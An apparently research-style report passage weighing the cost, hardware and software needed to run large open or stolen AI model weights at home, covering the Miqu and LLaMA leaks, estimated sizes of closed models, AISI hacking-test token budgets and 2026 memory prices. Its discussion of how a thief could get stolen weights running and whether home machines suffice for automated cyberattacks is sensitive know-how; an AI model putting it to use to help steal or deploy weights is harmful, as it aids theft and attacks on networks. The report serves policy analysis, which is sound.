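| M3 Ultra Mac Studio, $9,499 | 1 | 3.5 million | $2.70 |
| Eight rented H200 GPUs | about 17 | 680 million | $0.34–0.58 |

Even in the case most favourable to them, the home machines cost roughly 5 to 12 times as much per token. Someone who used the server for two hours a day would pay about $40 per million tokens. The difference in output is much larger, since the eight GPUs do as much in a day as the two-processor server does in about 14 months.

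For a single user, home machines compare well with data centre servers on price for a given speed, because the data centre's advantage comes almost entirely from sharing hardware among many users. Valiukas quotes a forum user's estimate of $300,000 for a server with eight B100 GPUs that runs DeepSeek at about 300 tokens per second, or $1,000 for each token per second. The equivalent figure for the two-processor server is about $860. Another build he mentions, with one EPYC processor and a gaming card, reached 14.5 tokens per second for about $5,000, or roughly $350 for each token per second.

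### Four kinds of use

**Private chat** needs the least speed. The two-processor server takes about 80 seconds to process a 200-token question and write a 500-token answer, and the owner can start reading after eight seconds. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, that delays the answer by 12 minutes. A Mac Studio running at 18 tokens per second cuts the delay to under five minutes, which is tolerable for a question that needs some thought.

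**Overnight jobs** suit home machines best because nobody is waiting for the results. In eight hours, the server could do the 50,000-token repair five times or summarise 60 documents of 8,000 tokens each. The M3 Ultra could summarise about 130 such documents. A laptop that streams Kimi K3 from its disk would need nearly five hours just to read one document at the speed its developers measured in July.

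Whether a home setup is fast enough for one coding agent depends on the machine and the owner's patience. Geerling considered 32 tokens per second definitely fast enough for programming through loosely worded requests, though he was referring to the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Viticci (2026), in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, found that a single Mac with 256 GB ran personal assistants and agents on local models very well. That Mac can't hold R1 at 4 bits, so his experience supports home use only of smaller models. People who linked several Macs to run the biggest models were less happy. Valiukas read about a dozen forum threads and found that most users thought EXO Labs' program worked for demonstrations but not for daily use, although some of the complaints predate version 1.0.

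Running **thousands of agents** at once is out of reach at home. vLLM reports that sixteen GB300 GPUs served 48 coding agents with Kimi K3 at about 63 tokens per second per agent, costing the operator $36.96 an hour. At that rate, a thousand agents would need over 330 GPUs and cost about $770 an hour, or $6.7 million a year. DeepSeek V4 Pro is much cheaper to serve. Twelve GPUs handled 256 agents for $27.72 an hour, so a thousand would cost about $108 an hour. Heim's and Ord's arguments are about this kind of work, and the high-floor view is right for it.

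### Harmful tasks that take few tokens

People who worry about leaked weights can reply that a dangerous task may be more like the overnight job. Hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provide some evidence. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one AISI test suite with at most 2.5 million tokens per task.

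How long that would take at home depends on how many of the 2.5 million tokens the model writes and how many are new input. If the mix matched a session in AgentX, the model would write only about 7,800 tokens and read 20,000 to 100,000 tokens of new input, which the two-processor server could do in 30 to 90 minutes. If the model wrote all 2.5 million, the server would need four days.

Longer attacks take more tokens. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI later reported that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. With earlier models, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. In a wider set of AISI tests, about 8% of tasks were solved only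 when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, gives the cost and time of one of these runs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the 32 steps in around 10 hours, using 100 million tokens at a cost of about $80. That is 80 cents per million tokens, so nearly all of them must have been cached input. If the run had the same mix of tokens as AgentX, it would contain about 310,000 output tokens and between 0.8 and 4 million uncached input tokens. The two-processor server would need 22 to 59 hours, not counting the slowdown from long text.

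That is close to the data centre's 10 hours. An attacker who can wait a week doesn't gain much from faster hardware, even if the first attempt or two fail. But the calculation assumes that the home model is as capable as the closed ones AISI tested and needs no more tokens, and it takes its proportions from ordinary programming. It shows that speed alone would not rule out such an attack from a home machine, but not that anyone could carry one out.

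### Renting instead of owning

Someone with the weights and a job too big for home hardware can rent GPUs. SemiAnalysis lists H200s at $1.22 to $2.05 per GPU-hour, depending on the kind of provider. Eight H200s, enough to run R1 at 8 bits, would therefore cost $9.76 to $16.40 an hour. At 50 tokens per second, writing the output in the 50,000-token example would take under 7 minutes, and reading the input would probably take seconds. The job would cost about $2 at the higher price if the provider billed by the minute.

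The $6,000 price of the home server would pay for renting the GPUs for 366 hours. With enough requests to keep them busy, the GPUs could process about 10 billion tokens in that time, which would take the home server about 17 years.

The largest open models cost a little more to run. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that serves the model to customers, describes a server with eight B300 GPUs that holds all of K3 and answers 16 requests at once at 32 tokens per second or more. Based on vLLM's estimate of what a B300 costs its operator, the server costs about $18 an hour to operate, and renting one would presumably cost somewhat more.

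Serious work with a frontier model may need data-centre hardware, as the high-floor view holds, but that is a small obstacle when renting eight H200s for a day costs less than $400. RAND's ceiling of half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, now looks cautious, since SemiAnalysis puts R1 at between $0.24 and $1.36 per million, depending on the speed each user gets.

The renter still has to put the weights on the provider's machine. This hardly matters if the model was openly released, but it is a real risk for a thief, and the risk grows with the size of the order because 330 GPUs attract more attention than eight.

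### The measurements that are missing

The dispute would be easier to settle if evaluators published how many tokens and hours the tasks of concern take. AISI plots progress against total tokens, which is useful for comparing models but is a poor guide to how long a task would take on home hardware, because that depends on the kind of token. A home server takes about 12 hours to read a million new tokens and 40 hours to write a million, while a million tokens that the model has already read add fairly little work.

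Evaluators would therefore have to count those three kinds separately, in both failed and successful attempts, and record whether the attacker could divide the work among several copies. They would also have to repeat the tests with open models of the size people run at home, because an agent that rereads the same files can double the token count. A $6,000 server is enough for a patient person if an attack needs a few hundred thousand written tokens, one after another, but a thousand attempts in one night would require renting a data centre's machines.

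## Whether open releases predict what a stolen model would need

The estimates for attacks and coding jobs on home machines assumed the owner already had good software for running the model. Such software soon existed for R1 and K3 because their developers wanted people to use the models and had published the designs. LLaMA leaked, but Meta had released the code for running it six days earlier. Someone who steals a closed model may get only the weights, without the design or the code to run them.

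A lack of documentation mainly increases the time and skill a thief needs. The hardware required depends more on the model's size and design, which developers of closed models rarely publish.

### What came with the open models

Meta's code made a large difference in March 2023. Presser told The Verge that it took "very little expertise" to generate text from the download, although Meta's poor default settings made the text look worse than necessary. R1 ran on software already written for V3. K3 needed a new program to run on a laptop, but WASTE's developers could write most of it from Moonshot's published description.

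They could also check their work against reference code. In the discussion on Moonshot AI's page, they report comparing every layer and finding that the final scores for the possible next tokens matched to within four millionths. A team without reference code might not notice a small mistake, because a model with one wrong setting can still write fluent text. The team could easily blame the compression for the lower quality, as early users of llama.cpp might have done when a wrong position setting made LLaMA incoherent.

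Software for one large model doesn't automatically run another. WASTE supports only the two attention methods in Moonshot's models. Its developers think R1 would be the easiest model to add because its attention and routing are similar, while many models with more conventional designs would need new attention code. Moonshot's page for K3 has ready-made commands for the server programs vLLM and SGLang, help that someone who stole an unreleased model wouldn't have.

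A stolen copy could run faster than an open release. According to WASTE's developers, Moonshot's technical report describes a mechanism for guessing several tokens ahead, but the released weights don't include it. A thief who copied everything a developer uses to serve its model might also get such a mechanism, which could speed up the model.

### The Miqu leak

The case most similar to LLaMA's involves a model from Mistral, an AI company in Paris. Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted files for a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone linked to them on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. People guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized".

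Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that the model was his company's. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made it by retraining Meta's Llama 2 and finished the main training in September 2023, on the day it released its first open model, Mistral 7B.

The leaked copy was ready for home use. miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* lists three files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, at roughly 2, 4 and 5 bits per weight, all in the format that llama.cpp reads. The original description was only about 80 words (491 bytes), but it gave the prompt format, and users needed little else. The 4-bit file would fit on two 24 GB gaming cards or a 64 GB Mac. It takes 55 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, so a person with suitable hardware could have run the model about an hour after finding the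 link.

By 30 January, a user had tested the 4-bit version on a local machine. TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak unveils Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024) quotes the user's score of 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. The user said this beat every other model's score except GPT-4's. EQ-Bench is a narrow test, but The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu equalled or beat Mistral's best open model in most of the first community tests.

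Other volunteers adapted the files. On 30 January, 152334H uploaded a 16-bit version that standard AI software could load as an ordinary Llama model. 152334H's *miqu-1-70b-sf* describes its matrices as arranged "less wrongly" than in another volunteer's conversion. The 16-bit version took up about 138 GB but contained no more information than the 48.8 GB source file, because the rounding cannot be undone. A day later, two hobbyists published a further-trained version, which Featherless' *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) describes as a quick experiment. Nexesenex's *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* (2024) offers smaller copies for graphics cards with as little as 16 GB of memory.

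Mensch proposed an edit, titled "Might consider attribution", to the files' description. Mistral didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files, and the page still listed all three about a year later.

Miqu is good evidence that a closed model can spread and improve quickly once someone posts it. It is much weaker evidence about models with an unfamiliar design. Mistral had built Miqu from Llama 2, which llama.cpp already supported, and someone had compressed the model before the leak. At 70 billion parameters, it was also no larger than Meta's biggest open model at the time.

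One of Nexesenex's tests suggests how much missing information could weaken a model. Miqu uses a value of 1,000,000 for a setting that controls how the model encodes each token's position, while most Llama 2 models use 10,000. The leaked files contained the right value. When Nexesenex ran one of them with the usual Llama 2 value instead, its perplexity on short passages rose about 15%, from 4.65 to 5.34. Someone who had only the weights and assumed an ordinary Llama design would have got a noticeably weaker model, without an error message to indicate the problem.

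### How large closed models may be

Outsiders estimate the size of closed models from the developers' hardware, remarks by people in the industry and the computation available for training. The table gives some estimates from spring 2026 and the memory a model of each size would need at 4 bits per weight.

| Model | Estimated total parameters | Basis | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.5 trillion | statement by Elon Musk, whose company makes it | 250 GB |
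| GPT-5 | 0.3–0.9 trillion | memory of eight-GPU servers, quality of Chinese models | 150–450 GB |
| GPT-5 | about 2 trillion | an NVIDIA presentation | 1,000 GB |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 trillion | memory of Amazon's AI servers | 1,500 GB |
| Claude Opus, version unclear | 5 trillion | remark by Musk, a competitor | 2,500 GB |
| Claude Mythos | 10 trillion | training computation, memory of Google's AI systems | 5,000 GB |

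The two figures for GPT-5 show how uncertain these estimates are. The higher one comes from a presentation by NVIDIA's CEO, Jensen Huang, which included a 2-trillion-parameter "GPT-MoE" whose maximum text lengths matched those of GPT-5. But NVIDIA may have been using a stand-in model of about GPT-4's rumoured size. The figure for Opus 4 assumes that Anthropic designed the model for a group of Amazon chips with 6 TB of memory in total, stored the weights at 8 bits and left half the memory for users' key-value caches.

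The estimate for Mythos begins with the chips that a 300-megawatt data centre could hold. Running for three months at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. If the developer trains on 120 tokens per active parameter, then

training operations = 6 × active parameters × (120 × active parameters) = 720 × (active parameters)²

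For 10²⁷ training operations, the formula gives about 1.2 trillion active parameters. Because a model with fewer active parameters is cheaper to run, the estimate is perhaps 800 billion active parameters and around 10 trillion in total. This estimate may well be too high. With a tenth of the training computation, the formula gives only about 370 billion active parameters.

If the estimates are roughly right, GPT-5 was smaller than K3 and Opus 4 was only slightly larger than K3, which people have already run at home. A 10-trillion-parameter model would be much harder to run. Holding its 5 TB of weights would take at least 40 of the small DGX Spark computers, while K3 ran on 16.

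### Active parameters

A closed model could also be slower on home hardware than an open one of the same size. The estimate for Mythos assumes it uses about one in eight of its parameters for each token, while K3 uses about one in 27. If K3 used one in eight, it would have 350 billion active parameters instead of 104 billion, and a computer would have to read 3.4 times as much data for each token.

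One plausible reason for such a difference is that Chinese developers have had less computing power for training, which favours models with few active parameters. A developer with more chips can train and serve a model with more active parameters, so the low counts that made R1 and K3 practical on home machines may partly reflect a shortage that American companies don't share.

The main evidence that open models are a fair guide to the speed of OpenAI's closed models is its open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, or one in 23. The comparison holds if the closed models use a similar share of their parameters.

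The difference matters most for a laptop that streams weights from its disk. With 800 billion active parameters at 4 bits, each token requires reading 400 GB of weights. If nearly all of that had to come from the SSD in the MacBook that ran K3, one token would take about half a minute, ten times as long as K3 took in July. A 100-word answer would then take over an hour.

### Stolen code and unfamiliar chips

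A theft may include the code needed to run the model. Both known leakers of large models probably had legitimate access from outside the company. Presser thought LLaMA came from an approved researcher, and Mensch said Miqu came from a customer's employee. A developer that gives outsiders a copy to run must also give them the means to run it. An intruder who copies files from a developer's internal storage might find the weights without the program that runs them, or find the program in pieces that work only with the company's other systems.

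Even complete code might not run on a home computer. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon and Google, and a program written for dozens of those chips won't work on a Mac. But the weights are numbers, which any processor can use. Meta's LLaMA code needed NVIDIA's chips, but Gerganov got the model working on a Mac because he could see from the code and paper what to calculate. Stolen code would probably be most useful to a home user as an exact description of the design.

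Without the code, a thief would have to work out the design from the weights and from what is publicly known. RAND's report describes this as possible. Most large models share a broad design of attention and expert layers, and Miqu shows that a company may build a closed model directly on an open one. A stolen model similar to an open one would need only small changes to existing software. Still, those changes have to be exactly right, and a developer with a valuable secret is more likely than Mistral was to have changed the design in ways outsiders don't know about.

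### Whether a thief would have volunteers

The early runs on home computers depended on many people who didn't know each other. Presser's copies and Gerganov's program both helped LLaMA spread, and improved copies of Miqu appeared within two days. People with different computers find different faults, and in the discussion of WASTE one user offered to test the program on a variety of machines.

A thief who published the weights would probably attract the same help, and more of it if the model were better than anything openly available. Some skilled people would refuse to work with stolen weights, and companies such as Hugging Face might remove the files, but Meta's takedown requests in 2023 didn't stop LLaMA from spreading. The open releases are therefore a fairly good guide to how soon people would have working software for a publicly leaked model.

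A thief who wants to keep the theft secret can't ask for help on a forum, because describing an error message could reveal what the model is, and a watermark could reveal where the copy came from. A government could use its own engineers, but it would also have data centres, so it would have little reason to run the model on a Mac. The lack of outside help and the cost of hardware would both matter most to small groups, such as criminals with a few programmers.

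AI models can now supply some of the missing help. One day after WASTE came out, a user had Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a home computer, review the program's 23 C files and 17 Python files. The model's report explained how the program worked and identified a moderately serious flaw, although many of its figures came from the developers' documentation. Reviewing documented code is easier than reconstructing a design without documentation. But coding agents can do much of the programming that took volunteers days in 2023, and a thief can use them without telling other people about the theft.

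Poor software can also increase the hardware a thief needs, as oversized key-value caches apparently did in early Mac runs of V3. A group running a stolen model with crude software might need several times as much memory for long texts as the open community would need a few months after a release.

### Thefts and leaks in 2026

In October 2026, hackers obtained some model weights from Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that a breach early that month exposed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited number of accounts. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that in a second breach, the attackers reached the company's development machines through an outside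 cloud provider.

*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the exposed models as unfinished weights belonging to a few customers. None of the three accounts mentions anyone running or publishing them, so the case provides no evidence about hardware requirements. It does show that weights can be exposed at a company other than the model's developer.

According to 杨, the attackers wanted access tokens, which criminals can resell or use to run models at the victim's expense. Some companies have faced unexpected bills of more than $100,000 in a day from such attacks. Criminals who mainly want output from a good model can use someone else's account without having to deal with hardware, software or documentation.

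Anthropic had two other kinds of leak that spring. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* reports that a misconfigured website system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents in March, including details of an unreleased model. In April, a group of users reportedly gained access to Mythos by guessing its location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*), but being able to send prompts to a model doesn't give people its weights.

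### Evidence that would settle the question

Developers could resolve much of the uncertainty about hardware by publishing each closed model's total parameters, active parameters, bits per weight and key-value cache size per token. Competitors would learn something from exact figures, but rough ranges would be enough to show whether the K3 runs are a fair comparison. Developers could also give the figures confidentially to a government body such as AISI, which could publish estimates of the hardware needed.

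Measuring the effect of missing documentation would require a timed trial. Before releasing an open model, a developer could give the weights, under secure conditions, to engineers who hadn't seen its code or design. The developer could then measure how long they took to get correct output, and how much more memory their program used and how much slower it ran than the official one. Repeating the trial with and without coding agents would show how far AI can replace volunteers.

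DeepSeek-V3 provides a rough baseline. Its design and code were public, and llama.cpp took about ten days to support it. If engineers without the design or code needed two or three weeks to get a stolen model running, open releases would be a good guide to the timing, even for a secret theft. If they needed six months, a newer open model might have caught up with the stolen one by then.

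## Whether the hardware floor is falling or rising

Whether the hardware floor is falling or rising depends on what size of model a person wants. One of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models has 27 billion parameters and runs on Willison's laptop. Another, which Alibaba previewed on 19 July 2026, has 2.4 trillion, according to the investor Tunguz (2026).

The memory needed to run a model of a given ability has fallen quickly, while the memory needed to run the best open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since LLaMA. Memory prices also rose severalfold in 2026, so a new machine that can run a model people ran at home in 2025 now costs much more than it did then.

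### The same ability on one graphics card

*Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* is the main study of the first trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published it in August 2025. Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson estimated that models that fit on one gaming graphics card lag the best models in the world by 6 to 12 months.

They first worked out how large a model each card can hold:

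memory on the card = weights + key-value cache + overhead

They allowed 0.54 bytes per weight (typical at 4 bits), 6.6 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token text, and 2 GB for everything else. This set the limit at 28 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the 32 GB RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. For each measure, they fitted one straight line to the top scores of open models below the limit and another to the top scores of all models. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

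| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

Individual models in Epoch AI's data fit these averages. EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. The four measures are not independent, because the index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

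Somala and Emberson warn that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In their data, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in October 2024. On MMLU-Pro, however, it scored 52% to Claude's 77%. Whether the difference comes from tuning or from how little knowledge fits in so few weights, someone who saw only the GPQA Diamond score would badly overrate the model.

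*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models of any size were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. If small models gain as much from public questions as open models do overall, Epoch AI's range becomes roughly 10 to 16 months.

The limits on size also assume fairly short texts. Somala and Emberson note that reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens on average, which would raise the cache to 15 GB. By their formula, the RTX 5090 would then hold only about 25 billion parameters, too few for most of the leading models in their 2025 sample. But they also left out models that need main memory as well as the card, and including those would shorten the lag a little.

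### What has happened since the study

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have repeated the study. Its *Open-weight models*, a list of its work through the end of October 2026, has newer estimates only for open models of any size. Those models trailed the best closed models by four months on average between January and May 2026. They trailed by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities and by about 7 months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Few people could run the leading open models on a gaming card, so these figures can't stand in for an updated study of models that fit on one.

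MMLU-Pro scores allow a rough update. *The LLM Time Machine* (jhammant) gives a score of 86 for Qwen3.6 27B, which came out in April 2026. In Epoch AI's data, the first model to reach 86 was Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, 13 months earlier. The same comparison for EXAONE 4.0, which scored 82 in July 2025, gives a lag of 7 months. The longer lag may not mean that small models have fallen further behind, because top scores on this benchmark are now close together. Qwen3.6 27B was one point and eight months behind GPT-5, which scored 87.

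The improvement is easier to see on unchanged hardware. jhammant compared models on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The best model in September 2024 had 72 billion parameters, scored 71 on MMLU-Pro and generated 8 tokens per second. Qwen3.6 has 27 billion parameters and generates 22 tokens per second.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the Artificial Analysis index score of the best open model that could run on a MacBook with the most memory Apple offered. The score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while that memory stayed at 128 GB. Two changes account for most of the rise. Mixture-of-experts models arrived in August 2025 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 33, and in April 2026 Qwen3.6 27B reached 46 with a 15 GB file. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 47, has 284 billion parameters and fits in 81 GB only when most of its weights are compressed to about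 2 bits each. Artificial Analysis tested the uncompressed model, so the laptop version probably scores lower and may well be no better than Qwen3.6.

Small models have continued to improve. Apple tested the newer Qwen 3.8 27B on a Mac Studio, where it used up to 68 GB at 16 bits with a long prompt, but Willison's compressed copy is a 17 GB file. In *166 posts tagged “local-llms”*, a page of his blog, Willison reports that this model, running on a laptop, could interpret the raw weights of another machine-learning model, given to it as text. Researchers had announced only a day earlier that frontier models, GPT-6 Astra in particular, could do this. The laptop result is surprising, but the models are hardly equal, because the frontier models could also change the weights and Willison was trying one of the researchers' own examples.

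### The largest open models

The table lists some of the largest notable open models since LLaMA and the cheapest kind of machine that could hold each one in memory. The sizes of the three Llama models and Kimi K2.6 are estimates based on 4.8 bits per weight, the average in the 4-bit copy of R1. Intelligibberish (2026) gives Kimi K2.6's parameter count. K3's size is that of Unsloth's 4-bit copy, which is somewhat larger than Moonshot's own files.

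| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Size at about 4 bits | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 65 billion | 39 GB | desktop with 64 GB |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 42 GB | desktop with 64 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 243 GB | server with 256 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 405 GB | old server with 512 GB |
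| Kimi K2.6 | spring 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 600 GB | server with 768 GB |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,510 GB | server with 1,536 GB |

Total parameters grew 43-fold in 41 months. Active parameters rose to 405 billion with Llama 3.1 and then fell sharply, and K3 has only 1.6 times as many as LLaMA 65B. So the need for memory capacity has grown far more than the need for bandwidth. Someone who can afford enough memory to run K3 will get a tolerable speed, which was not true of Llama 3.1.

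Computers have not kept up with this growth. In March 2025 the largest Mac Studio had 512 GB of memory, enough for R1 at 4 bits. The largest one still has 512 GB, about a third of what K3 needs. Even Unsloth's smallest copy of K3, which is considerably less accurate, needs 610 GB. Unsloth suggests running it on a 512 GB Mac linked to a second device with 128 GB, or on an NVIDIA DGX Station, a desktop with 748 GB that costs almost $91,100. Unsloth is also trying to get a copy under 512 GB without damaging the model.

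Comparing R1 with K3 may seem unfair because K3 can do more. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while K3 and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay for. The claim about R1 is exaggerated, since DeepSeek's service was generating 168 billion tokens a day soon after R1's release. But if they are right that open models have become more useful for paid work, the models that made this possible are also the hardest to run at home.

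Model size may not keep growing at this rate. K3.1 Pro, which followed K3 in November, has the same number of parameters. But one release is not enough to establish a trend, and Moonshot is not the only developer building models of this size, since the Qwen 3.8 preview is also large.

### Muse Spark Open on Apple's newest Macs

In October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, the 816-billion-parameter model that Apple tested on its Macs. Apple gives the model's size as more than 1.6 TB at 16 bits and about 493 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version is slightly smaller than the memory of a 512 GB Mac Studio, but running it also requires working memory, so it needs at least two of these machines. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* reports that Meta's setup guide also allows four Macs with 256 GB each.

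Apple measured its 36 tokens per second on four M5 Ultra Macs after an 8,192-token prompt. The model reads about 25 GB of weights per token (493 × 42 ÷ 816), so one M5 Ultra with enough memory could generate at most about 47 tokens per second. The four machines therefore still lose a lot of time exchanging results, as the M3 Ultra clusters of 2025 did. Their speed is fine for a conversation and, on short texts, for one coding agent.

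The cost, however, has risen. In December 2025, Geerling's four Macs cost $39,596 and had 1.5 TB of memory between them. Four 256 GB Macs with the faster version of the chip now cost $43,196, or $10,799 each, and have 1 TB in total. Two 512 GB machines, with the same total memory, cost $44,598.

*Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that Meta worked closely with Apple to make the model run on the M5 Ultra. Apple released the matching version of MLX, its software for running models, on the day it published its results, and both companies gave buyers instructions. These preparations were unusual. With LLaMA, DeepSeek-V3 and K3, volunteers got the models running on home machines after the weights came out, which took between a few days and ten days.

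This supports the moving-floor view, because two companies deliberately lowered the software part of the floor. The result also depended heavily on their choices, which could have been different. If Meta had made the model perhaps a tenth smaller, it might have run on one 512 GB Mac and cost half as much to run. Apple sells the computers, so it has little reason to object if a customer needs two. Someone with stolen weights could not expect such help.

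Apple has both lowered and raised the floor. MacRumors' *Mac Studio 512GB RAM Option Disappears Amid Global DRAM Shortage* (2026) reports that the company stopped offering its highest-memory Mac in March 2026. It did not take orders for a successor until 28 October, with deliveries from late November. For most of the year, nobody could buy a new Mac with enough memory for R1 at 4 bits, although the model and its software were freely available and had worked on such a machine in 2025.

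### Memory prices in 2025 and 2026

Demand from data centres caused the shortage. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, estimates that memory and flash storage make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68% in 2027. It also forecasts that their total capital spending will grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, so their spending on memory and flash storage would more than double in 2027.

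Supply has barely responded. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4%. These figures imply that the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level.

Prices of memory for home computers have risen even more. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* lists 128 GB of DDR5, the current type of desktop memory, at $3,399. MemRadar's *Crucial 64GB DDR5 5600MHz Price Tracker* shows a median price of $178 in 2024 and $184 in 2025. In October 2026 the same kit cost $1,245, nearly seven times as much.

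Apple's prices rose more slowly at first and then caught up.

| Date | Mac Studio prices |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | $9,499 with 512 GB (M3 Ultra) |
| March 2026 | 512 GB withdrawn; upgrade to 256 GB rises from $1,600 to $2,000 |
| May 2026 | 256 GB withdrawn; only 96 GB left |
| June 2026 | 96 GB model rises by $1,300 to $5,299 |
| October 2026 | $22,299 with 512 GB (M5 Ultra) |

*Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (Miller, 2026) gives the last price, and TechRadar gives the rest of the timeline. The newer machine has about 1.5 times the memory bandwidth but costs 2.3 times as much. TechRadar calculates that upgrading from 96 GB to 512 GB of memory cost $9.62 per gigabyte on the old model and costs $37.26 per gigabyte on the new one.

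The largest amounts of memory have become especially expensive. The first upgrade on the M5 Ultra, from 96 GB to 256 GB, costs $25 per gigabyte, and the next, to 512 GB, costs about $45. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model* that a buyer can get the same total memory and a second computer for less money. People used to split a model across two machines when no single machine was big enough. Now doing so is also cheaper, though it is more trouble.

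### What Carrigan's server would cost now

Carrigan's $6,000 server from January 2025 ran R1 at 8 bits. Its 768 GB of memory cost about $3,400. Server memory modules differ from desktop ones, so desktop prices give only an estimate of what that memory would cost today.

At the median price of desktop DDR5, $18.43 per gigabyte, 768 GB of server memory would now cost about $14,200. But in early 2025, Carrigan's modules cost about 50% more per gigabyte than the desktop kit. If their price has risen in the same proportion as the kit's, they now cost about $23,000. With $2,600 for the other parts, the total would be roughly $17,000 to $26,000, or three to four times the original price.

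The server would run R1 no faster than before. Li (2026) reported in July, in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes*, that contract prices for server modules were likely to rise by more than 30% that quarter, so the higher estimate is plausible. The same money would rent eight H200 GPUs for 1,000 to 1,600 hours, up from 366 hours in the earlier comparison, so anyone who doesn't need to keep the weights on their own premises now has less reason to buy.

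Carrigan's $3,400 would now buy about 184 GB of memory at the desktop price. That is too little for R1 at any precision above about 2 bits, but enough for DeepSeek V4 Flash at 4 bits, which takes roughly 170 GB. People who bought their machines before the shortage are much better off, because they can run each improved model that fits without paying more.

### Forecasts for small devices

Several people have predicted when models as capable as today's best will run on personal devices. Hesamation (2026) reproduces a prediction by Yuchen Jin, who wrote in August that a gaming PC would run "Fable 5-class intelligence" at a decent speed by the end of 2027. Fable 5 is a closed Anthropic model that was available by summer 2026.

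Jin's timing is plausible. With Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months, a model running on one gaming card would match Fable 5's benchmark scores by about mid-2027 at the latest. In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, an essay forecasting when laptops will reach this level, Pateder expects real-world performance to take another 6 to 12 months to catch up. Together these estimates give a range from mid-2027 to mid-2028, with Jin's date in the middle.

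Jin's evidence on cost is less reassuring. He compares a 2024 PC with a 2026 one. The first had an RTX 4090 and ran the dense Llama 3 70B at about 2 tokens per second, and the second has an RTX 5090 and runs V4 Flash at about 24. A factor of about 5 in that twelvefold increase comes from V4 Flash using 13 billion parameters per token instead of 70 billion. Neither model fits in its graphics card's memory. The 2026 PC also needs well over 100 GB of main memory, and at Tom's Hardware's price, 128 GB costs more than the graphics card did in 2025.

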